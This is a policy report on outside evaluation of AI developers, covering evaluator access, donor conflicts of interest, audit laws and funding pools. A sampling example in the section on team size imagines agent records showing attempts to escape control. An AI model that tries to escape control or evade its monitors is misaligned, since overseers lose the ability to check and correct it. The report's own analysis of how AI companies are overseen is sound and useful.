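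AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. This gives readers a fixed set of terms to look for, whereas an evaluator that wrote its own description could leave out embarrassing conditions. METR and Apollo are also fairly open about their conditions. METR promised that its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and calls this "meta-transparency". Accenture's reporting terms were still unsettled in October, so outsiders could not yet judge them.

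Documenting the conditions of an evaluation does not make them adequate. An evaluator could follow a reporting standard scrupulously and still have had access to only one model for a week, with a company employee in the room. Disclosing those conditions would at least show readers how little weight to give the result.

### What six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and that some problems will go unreviewed. By Glass.ai's count, Anthropic had about 20 people in safety work for each member of METR's team.

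The Hugging Face investigation had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The three researchers had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

A small team of evaluators can still learn a lot if it chooses which records to read. Suppose a fictional company, Halden AI, has 2,000 records of odd behaviour by its agents, and ten of them show a serious attempt to escape control. Evaluators who read 100 records at random have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. But if they find none, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 60 of the 2,000 records show such an attempt. If Halden picks the 100 records, the evaluators can't draw any such conclusion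 about the other 1,900.

The objection that the company sets the scope is therefore more serious than the objection about numbers. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study and the models and tests that Transluce will see. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Anthropic's agreement does let METR report on the company's practices.

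Evaluators' limited access to employees is another weak point at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee with a serious worry, especially weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over information-sharing. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that evaluators had been negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had publicly promised employee-like access.

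OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The access is deeper than before. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in expected two days at OpenAI and got six, spread over three visits, which makes 18 working days between them. If Apollo's six staff work full-time for four months, they will have roughly 500 working days. When OpenAI described its use of outside testers in November 2025, it emphasised tests of early model versions before release, but Apollo and METR will now see records from training itself.

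Trade secrets are also a real concern. A rival that learned how OpenAI trained its latest model could save months of work, and an evaluator who moves between companies could reveal such information by accident. This risk justifies security checks, confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before an evaluator joins a competitor. But it doesn't explain why METR should study only one training run, since evaluators who can keep the details of one run confidential can presumably do the same for another.

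Calling the arrangements pilots is a fair defence, but only for a few months. OpenAI's terms are better than nothing but clearly less than Altman promised. The follow-up assessments planned for 2027 should show whether the company intended these limited terms to be temporary.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Regulators do this because a big bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, and the same is true of an AI developer.

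Bank examiners have much more power than outside evaluators of AI companies, however. An American bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away after a harsh report. The law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can then order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. If METR found that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without the safeguards it had promised, METR could publish a report but could not stop the training.

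Some critics compare these evaluators to accounting firms that audit the companies paying them, and conclude that only state regulation is enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The comparison fits Accenture much better than METR. State powers aren't sufficient either. In 2023 the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

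Unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential, METR can tell the public what it finds. But publicity is the only pressure METR can apply, so redaction damages its work more than secrecy damages an examiner's. An examiner can act on evidence without publishing it, while an evaluator whose evidence is redacted may be left with a conclusion that the company can dismiss as opinion. A government could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to send their unredacted reports to a regulator with the power to act. Under the current agreement, Transluce's full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

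## Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

METR accepts no payment from AI developers, but a non-profit that refuses company money can still depend on a company's value. Donors to such a non-profit may include a foundation that holds the company's shares, an early investor, or employees who give away part of their pay. OpenAI also has its own foundation. All of these donors have more to give when the company their money comes from does well.

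An evaluator funded by a foundation that owns shares in an AI company has much more to fear from annoying the foundation's staff than from lowering the company's share price. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $4 billion in shares of the fictional Halden AI. It gives away 5% of its assets each year, or $500 million, of which $10 million goes to an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a harsh report on Halden, and Halden's share price falls by 5%. The foundation loses $200 million, so it gives away $10 million less each year. If it cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses $200,000, or 2% of its grant. But if the foundation's staff resent the report and don't renew the grant, the evaluator loses all $10 million.

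### Who holds the shares

Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, but Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which suggests that it is Good Ventures, the couple's main philanthropic vehicle.

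Tax records do not confirm this. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the Good Ventures Foundation's latest available filing shows $10.1 billion in assets. The filing lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, and it does not mention Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so a later filing should list them if the foundation still holds them directly.

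Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and observes its board meetings, according to the online commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its scoring method and other projects. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019.

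Anthropic's employees could soon give far more than either investor. About half of them are in a programme that matches donated shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports, citing the prospectus, that matching the shares employees gave in August 2026 cost the company $2 billion. It paid with about 28 million non-voting shares. The seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare.

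A charity that receives such shares may have a large financial interest in Anthropic but no say in how the company is run. The matching shares carry no votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which may make large donations to non-profits. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a grant from it would be hard to distinguish from company money.

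The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest of these donors. Its 26% stake was worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). A 10% fall in that valuation would cut the stake's value by about $22 billion, 22 times the minimum the foundation promised to spend on all its causes in 2026.

### How much safety funding this is

There is no reliable total for how much these donors have given to AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have directed about $336 million to the field since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. But it later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. It also says that a pledge of $37.8 billion is about seven times that amount, when it is more than 100 times. Its percentage is so uncertain that it is little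 better than a guess, although the New York Times also calls Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) between 2022 and 2023. Redwood Research had received about $25 million from the same donor by the time of the commentary. Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which could just reflect a gap between grants. But a group with finances like these has good reason to worry about what its largest donor thinks.

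Most of this money was made outside AI. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so a grant from him in 2022 depended very little on Anthropic's success. That dependence has grown with Anthropic's share price and will grow further if its employees become major donors. If 1% of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion, more than 80 times the contributions METR received in 2024.

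### The dispute over METR's donors

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, that these made up most of its portfolio, and that Good Ventures was the main funder of a network that included METR. He argued that METR could not afford to hurt Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". He asked Congress to investigate, and his post drew nearly five million views.

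David Sacks, another critic of METR's ties to Anthropic, had long made a broader charge against the company. In October 2025 he accused it of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he thought costly rules would keep out start-ups. This argument is about Anthropic's lobbying and could be right even if METR were completely independent.

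Moskovitz answered that he and Tuna got "no personal benefit" from the shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Both replies address only part of the accusation, because a foundation can want its endowment to grow even if its founders gain nothing, and Coefficient has more to distribute when Good Ventures has more money. METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it seeks "broad and independent funders".

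| Bass's claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | True by Moskovitz's own account, though his spokesman won't name the non-profit |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | This is the top of the likely range |
| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Possible, but the tax filing doesn't show it |
| The same money pays for journalism about AI's dangers | Partly true: Coefficient supplied most of the Tarbell Center's funding as of 2025, but Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting |
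| METR depends on Anthropic's share price | Not shown: the documented link is about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to METR's predecessor in 2022 |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | False: METR takes no company money, though it gets free use of models |

The $7.7 billion matches 0.8% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and Forbes estimates that the couple donated at most 0.8% of the company. But Bass also says that the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, so the donated shares would have grown to about $5.2 billion. The two estimates differ partly because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime, which reduced the percentage of the company that each old share represents.

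The claim about the portfolio is also doubtful. If the $10.1 billion in the tax filing were all in other assets, $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares would make up 43% of the total, and $5.2 billion would make up 34%. The percentage would be higher if the $10.1 billion already included some of the shares, or if the other assets had shrunk. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion, and the shares would be more likely to make up a majority of the portfolio.

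The most important remaining question is how much of the $71 million METR raised in 2026 came from donors who hold shares in the companies it evaluates. METR could publish that figure, but it would also need to ask intermediaries where their money came from, because grants made through them can leave the original donor unclear.

Bass's theory is also hard to test as he states it. He says that METR's donors want Anthropic to prosper and that alarm about AI helps the company, so he could cite either a mild report or an alarming one as proof. A fairer test would look at METR's statements about Anthropic's safeguards, since a donor who wanted the shares to rise would want the safeguards to sound good. METR has reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems, which counts against the theory.

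*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a better criticism, which does not depend on donors. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Financial auditors generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

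### Whether grantees go easy on the companies

Several organisations with such donors have criticised the companies anyway. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, which could suggest bias, but it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz himself said that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

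Open Philanthropy's staff compiled about 30 examples of colleagues and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, because some people doubted that this was common. The staff called the list a convenience sample, meaning they had used whatever examples were easy to find. Six were social media posts by one researcher. After a reader questioned another example, the staff conceded that it and one more came from journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

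Such a list shows that grantees can criticise companies in public, but not how often they hold back. Measuring that would require comparing a random sample of grantees with similar researchers who have other funding. The comparison should also count criticism of each company separately. The list includes grantees who signed the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn*, but criticism of OpenAI and Google DeepMind does not cost a donor with Anthropic shares any money.

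A more serious problem is that donors could bias the field through industrial selection, without affecting what any grantee says. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises an essay which argues that groups whose work suits the companies' continued operation will attract money, while groups that call for binding limits will struggle, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 20 equally good groups apply for grants, ten that favour voluntary safety measures and ten that want legal limits on Halden AI. The foundation funds eight of the first ten and four of the second. All 12 grantees say what they think, and the foundation can truthfully point to four harsh critics of Halden. But two-thirds of the funded groups favour voluntary measures, compared with half of the applicants.

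There is little evidence that donors with AI wealth are less likely to fund proposals for binding limits on AI. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". But Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, and rejected applicants to any funder may feel the same. Donors could also favor such proposals, because those who fear AI may prefer applicants who share that fear. Coefficient could let outside researchers compare anonymized accepted and rejected applications to see whether proposals for binding limits fail more often than others of similar quality.

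### Selling shares, recusal and donor caps

The most direct remedy is for donors to sell their shares in AI companies and diversify. If Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit had sold $500 million of Anthropic shares in early 2025, it would have missed a gain of about $4.7 billion by May 2026, which could have paid for malaria prevention as well as AI research. But past gains are a poor reason to keep the shares now, because the market price already reflects what investors expect. A foundation that sells gives up the chance of another large gain but also avoids the risk of a large loss, and its grantees would get a steadier income.

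Selling shares is harder while a company is private. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her donate them. Instead, in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity.

Some shareholders also want to keep their voting rights. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in January 2025, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He once said that she did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He added that selling would change little, since nobody would consider him impartial about a company his wife runs. Both sold some shares in April 2026.

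In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are. The owner gives up less control than it may seem, but the trust also achieves less. A foundation that puts Anthropic shares into a trust knows they are there until the trustee sells them, so the trust helps only if the trustee has instructions to diversify. The foundation then bears the same financial cost as if it had sold the shares itself, plus the trustee's fees.

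Recusal works well for conflicts that affect one person. According to its 2025 public summary, Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relationships and financial interests and to update the list at least once a year. Lawyers then decide whether a staff member must tell the other approvers about a conflict, have someone independent review the grant, or withdraw. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* overlooks these rules when it says that no mechanism prevents Karnofsky's connection to Anthropic from influencing grants.

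But the policy defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and official duties, and the summary does not mention shares that the main funder holds. A grantmaker with no Anthropic shares and no friends there could follow every rule while helping to distribute an endowment whose value rises with Anthropic's share price. All her colleagues would be in the same position, so nobody could take over if she withdrew. The foundation could hand decisions about evaluators to an outside panel, but it would lose some control over its money and might struggle to find experts without ties of their own.

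A non-profit can also limit how much it takes from any one donor, but a strict cap can greatly reduce its budget. Suppose an evaluator could raise $12 million from one large foundation and $8 million from many small donors. With a cap of 20% of the budget per donor, it could take only $2 million from the foundation, and its budget would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

An ordinary cap would also fail if several donors held shares in the same company. An evaluator that got a fifth of its money from each of five Anthropic shareholders would meet a 20% cap on each donor and still rely entirely on people who gain when Anthropic does well. The cap should therefore count all such donors together. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. To apply that standard to donors, evaluators would have to know what their donors own, and foundations could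 make this easy by publishing their holdings in AI companies every year.

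## Who pays the auditor in Gujarat's pollution experiment and in plans for AI

Evaluators who don't want money from AI companies or their shareholders need another source of funding. A government could pay them out of taxes, or make the companies contribute to a common fund and have a neutral body choose the evaluators. Economists have tested a common fund for auditors who measure factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

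### The factories of Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose its own auditor, negotiate the fee and pay it. An auditor who reported illegal emissions could get the factory into trouble, and could expect to lose that factory's business the next year.

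Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years on 473 factories. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- Each factory got an auditor drawn at random and could not choose another.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. Auditors did not know in advance which of their readings the engineers would check.
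- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

From rechecks at factories under the old system, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did. The clustering was suspicious even without the rechecks, since honest readings would have fallen on both sides of the limit.

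Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The legal limits had not changed, so these factories probably cut emissions because they expected honest reports.

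The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the central pool, because the same factories got random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks all at once. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the rechecks were real.

Payment from a pool would probably not have been enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no client to please can still save money by inventing the numbers. Suppose an honest audit costs the auditor $400 in staff time and laboratory fees, while inventing the numbers costs $50. Cheating then saves $350. If engineers recheck one audit in five, and an auditor they catch loses future work worth $3,000, the expected loss from cheating is $600, which is more than it saves. If they recheck only one in ten, the expected loss falls to $300 and cheating is profitable again.

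### An institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute is an example of how pooled funding can work for research. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions and other air pollution, and they share its core costs roughly equally. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and publishes its comments alongside them.

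The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had found that adults in the most polluted city died at a 26% higher rate than those in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles to early death. When the EPA relied on both studies to propose stricter limits, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

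The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared samples of the data with the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried many other statistical methods. In 2000 it reported a figure of 28% for the six cities, close to Harvard's 26%. It also found complications, such as a stronger link among people with less education. Car makers had helped pay for this work, which strengthened the case for regulating them.

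This is only one case, though an impressive one. The arrangement probably helped because a result that pleased the car makers would have annoyed the EPA, and no single car maker supplied enough of the money to threaten the institute. But the EPA's share depends on the government of the day. A grant record on HigherGov, a database of federal spending, describes an EPA award for the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030, including research on mixtures of pollutants from new technologies.

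Credit rating agencies are the standard example of the opposite arrangement. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to judge how likely the bonds are to be repaid, and an issuer can seek preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Those ratings had many other problems, including poor models of house prices, but an older episode isolates the effect of payment fairly well. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. In those years Standard & Poor's tended to rate the same bonds lower than Moody's did, and the gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers.

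### Anthropic's proposal

When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, it said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the company's preference for pooled or government money to a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments make large AI developers hire at least one qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would see unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and would publish a review that could criticise the developer's redactions. Anthropic also suggested paying for the evaluations with government money or a common industry fund, and making evaluators wait before they take jobs with developers.

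Anthropic also suggests that, to discourage companies from looking for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned to AI developers, particularly in high-stakes cases". Eventually a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

Together these measures would come close to the Gujarat system, but most of them are only suggestions. The firm requirement is that a developer hire an evaluator. The pool is listed among "additional safeguards" that a law could include, and agencies "could" assign evaluators at random. A legislature could follow all the firm recommendations and still let each developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

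### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

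The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an auditor to take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The agency must set out how it would suspend or end an auditor's designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest and misleading reports. Each designated auditor must report relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year.

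But no company has to hire such an auditor. One reason to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company was audited, although this doesn't settle the case. A developer that wants this protection has a reason to pick an auditor who is unlikely to find much. The agency could remove a very bad auditor from the scheme, but that would do little about a competent one who is slightly lenient.

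### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside check for developers of different sizes. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and it went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

A developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

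The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would grant the licences and would have to revoke them in certain cases, such as when a verifier lost its independence from the industry.

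| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the auditor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, by hiring another |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central pool | Not the factory |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or a random draw in some cases | Unsettled; a pool or government funding preferred | Not specified |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay | The company; the state can end the designation |
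| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer may pay | No limit on changing auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | No common fund, so presumably the developer | No limit on changing verifiers; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence |

The bill is much stronger on access and publication than today's voluntary arrangements. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's rechecks.

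Another rule would give verifiers a reason to be strict. If a developer's safeguards proved inadequate, its verifier would lose its licence unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

The weak point is that a developer could still replace a verifier it disliked. Suppose a fictional developer, Halden AI, can choose among six licensed verifiers and pays the one it hires $10 million a year. If that verifier writes a harsh report, Halden can hire another for the following year. The first verifier keeps its licence and its legal rights but loses $10 million, and the other five know that it lost the money because of its report.

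Congress could fix much of this without a pool by setting fixed terms of, say, four years and letting a developer end one early only with the Under Secretary's consent. Under a milder rule already in force, an American public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. The Under Secretary might add such a rule for AI, since the bill requires that official to write conflict-of-interest requirements for verifiers.

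The bill would also stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the related state laws this clause targets. California's SB 813 might survive because it puts no duty on developers. But a state that wanted to test random assignment or a compulsory fund would probably have to persuade Congress first.

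### What a levy of 0.1% would buy

A small levy on developers' revenue could pay for a substantial number of evaluators. If six developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, and the largest earned half of it, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, of which the largest would pay $50 million. Each developer would pay about nine hours' worth of its revenue.

If an evaluator costs $400,000 in pay and another $200,000 in computing, security and administration, the pool could work like this:

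- It sets aside $10 million for second teams that repeat some of the tests.
- The remaining $90 million pays for 150 evaluators.
- Divided equally, that is 25 for each developer. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six.

Anthropic alone plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, based on figures from The Straits Times. That is twice what the levy in this example would raise from all six companies.

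The levy would have to be compulsory. If the fund were voluntary, the largest developer could leave after a harsh report and take half the money with it, so the evaluators would depend on that developer nearly as much as if it had hired them directly.

Even a compulsory levy would give evaluators some financial interest in the industry's growth. If revenue fell by 30% after a safety scandal, the pool would also fall by 30%, perhaps just when evaluators had the most work. Charging the levy on average revenue over three years would reduce the drop. After two years at $100 billion and one at $70 billion, the average would be $90 billion, and the pool would shrink by only 10%.

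Defining AI revenue would also cause arguments. A company that sells only AI models can't easily hide what it earns from them, but a search engine or office software company can add AI to an existing product and claim that customers are paying for the rest of the product. Anthropic's framework defines large developers partly by "AI-derived revenue", which doesn't settle how to count revenue from such products.

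### Too few experts

In Gujarat, auditors could be assigned to plants at random because any qualified auditor could measure any chimney. AI audits are harder to assign this way, since an expert on biological weapons can't simply take over a study of deceptive agents. Few people know enough about training advanced models to audit the companies that do it, and those companies pay such people very well.

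Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, replies that a licensed market would create its own supply of auditors, and expects former AI company engineers, people from the insurance industry and staff of government AI institutes to set up firms. It traces the idea of a licensed market to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which a government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

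More money and steady demand would surely attract people, but many of the best candidates would come from the companies they were going to assess, and some would still own shares in them. Suppose 300 people could do the work well and 150 of them have left a developer in the past two years. A two-year waiting period before assessing any developer would leave 150 people for the 150 posts in the levy example. Barring people only from assessing their former employer would exclude far fewer candidates, but it would let them assess that employer's rivals.

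Policy Gradients also expects each auditor to build up a track record that clients can compare, but credit rating agencies had track records too. Reputation encourages rigour when the customer wants an accurate answer, so it matters who the customer is. A pool could make the public the customer. It could also draw evaluators at random from those with the right speciality and keep each team in place for several years so that the team could learn how the company works.

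Experts assessing AI would still disagree more often than pollution auditors do. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's figure and the legal limit. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could reach different answers, so a lenient one would be hard to catch. Rechecks would work best on narrow claims, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests.

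### Capture of the pool

The companies that pay into a pool could come to influence it. If the six developers in the levy example had seats on its board, they might appoint lenient evaluators, and none of them would have to interfere in its own case. They compete for customers, but they share an interest in lenient inspections. The Health Effects Institute avoids this by getting half its core funding from the government and giving scientists control of the studies. A levy could also go straight to a public body with no developers on its board.

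This would let politicians influence the pool instead. An administration that wanted faster AI development could appoint lenient evaluators to every company at once, whereas under the present voluntary system METR can publish a critical report whatever the government thinks. Reserving part of the pool for evaluators chosen by a court or a university panel would reduce this risk but make the system more complicated. The FRONTIER Act includes a smaller safeguard, a yearly report by Congress's auditors on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry.

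The history of credit ratings suggests that assignment by a public body also has strong opponents. In 2010 Congress told the US financial regulator to study a system in which a board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The regulator published a study and held a public discussion but never created the board, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

### Cost to small companies

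Audits can favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A $2 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million, but only 0.004% for a company with $50 billion. If companies instead paid for audits through a pooled levy of 0.1% of revenue, the start-up would pay $20,000.

The other common answer is to exempt small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that it covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The bill's thresholds largely support his claim, although some of its reporting rules apply to any developer that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue. A start-up would have to pay for an annual audit only after spending $1 billion on AI in three years, and a $2 million audit is a minor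 expense at that scale.

Exemptions carry a risk if dangerous models become cheaper to build. The Under Secretary would have to review the bill's thresholds every two years but could only raise them, so a small developer with a dangerous model might never be required to hire an auditor. Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense. A pool would then be even more useful, because it could send evaluators to a small company that could not afford to hire them.

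## The Alignment Project and public computing for outside researchers

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, pools contributions from governments, foundations and companies to fund grants for alignment research. Its backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a test of whether developers can pay for outside research without steering it.

### How the fund chooses projects

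The fund opened with just over £15 million. More backers joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

Even the original £15 million was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed.)

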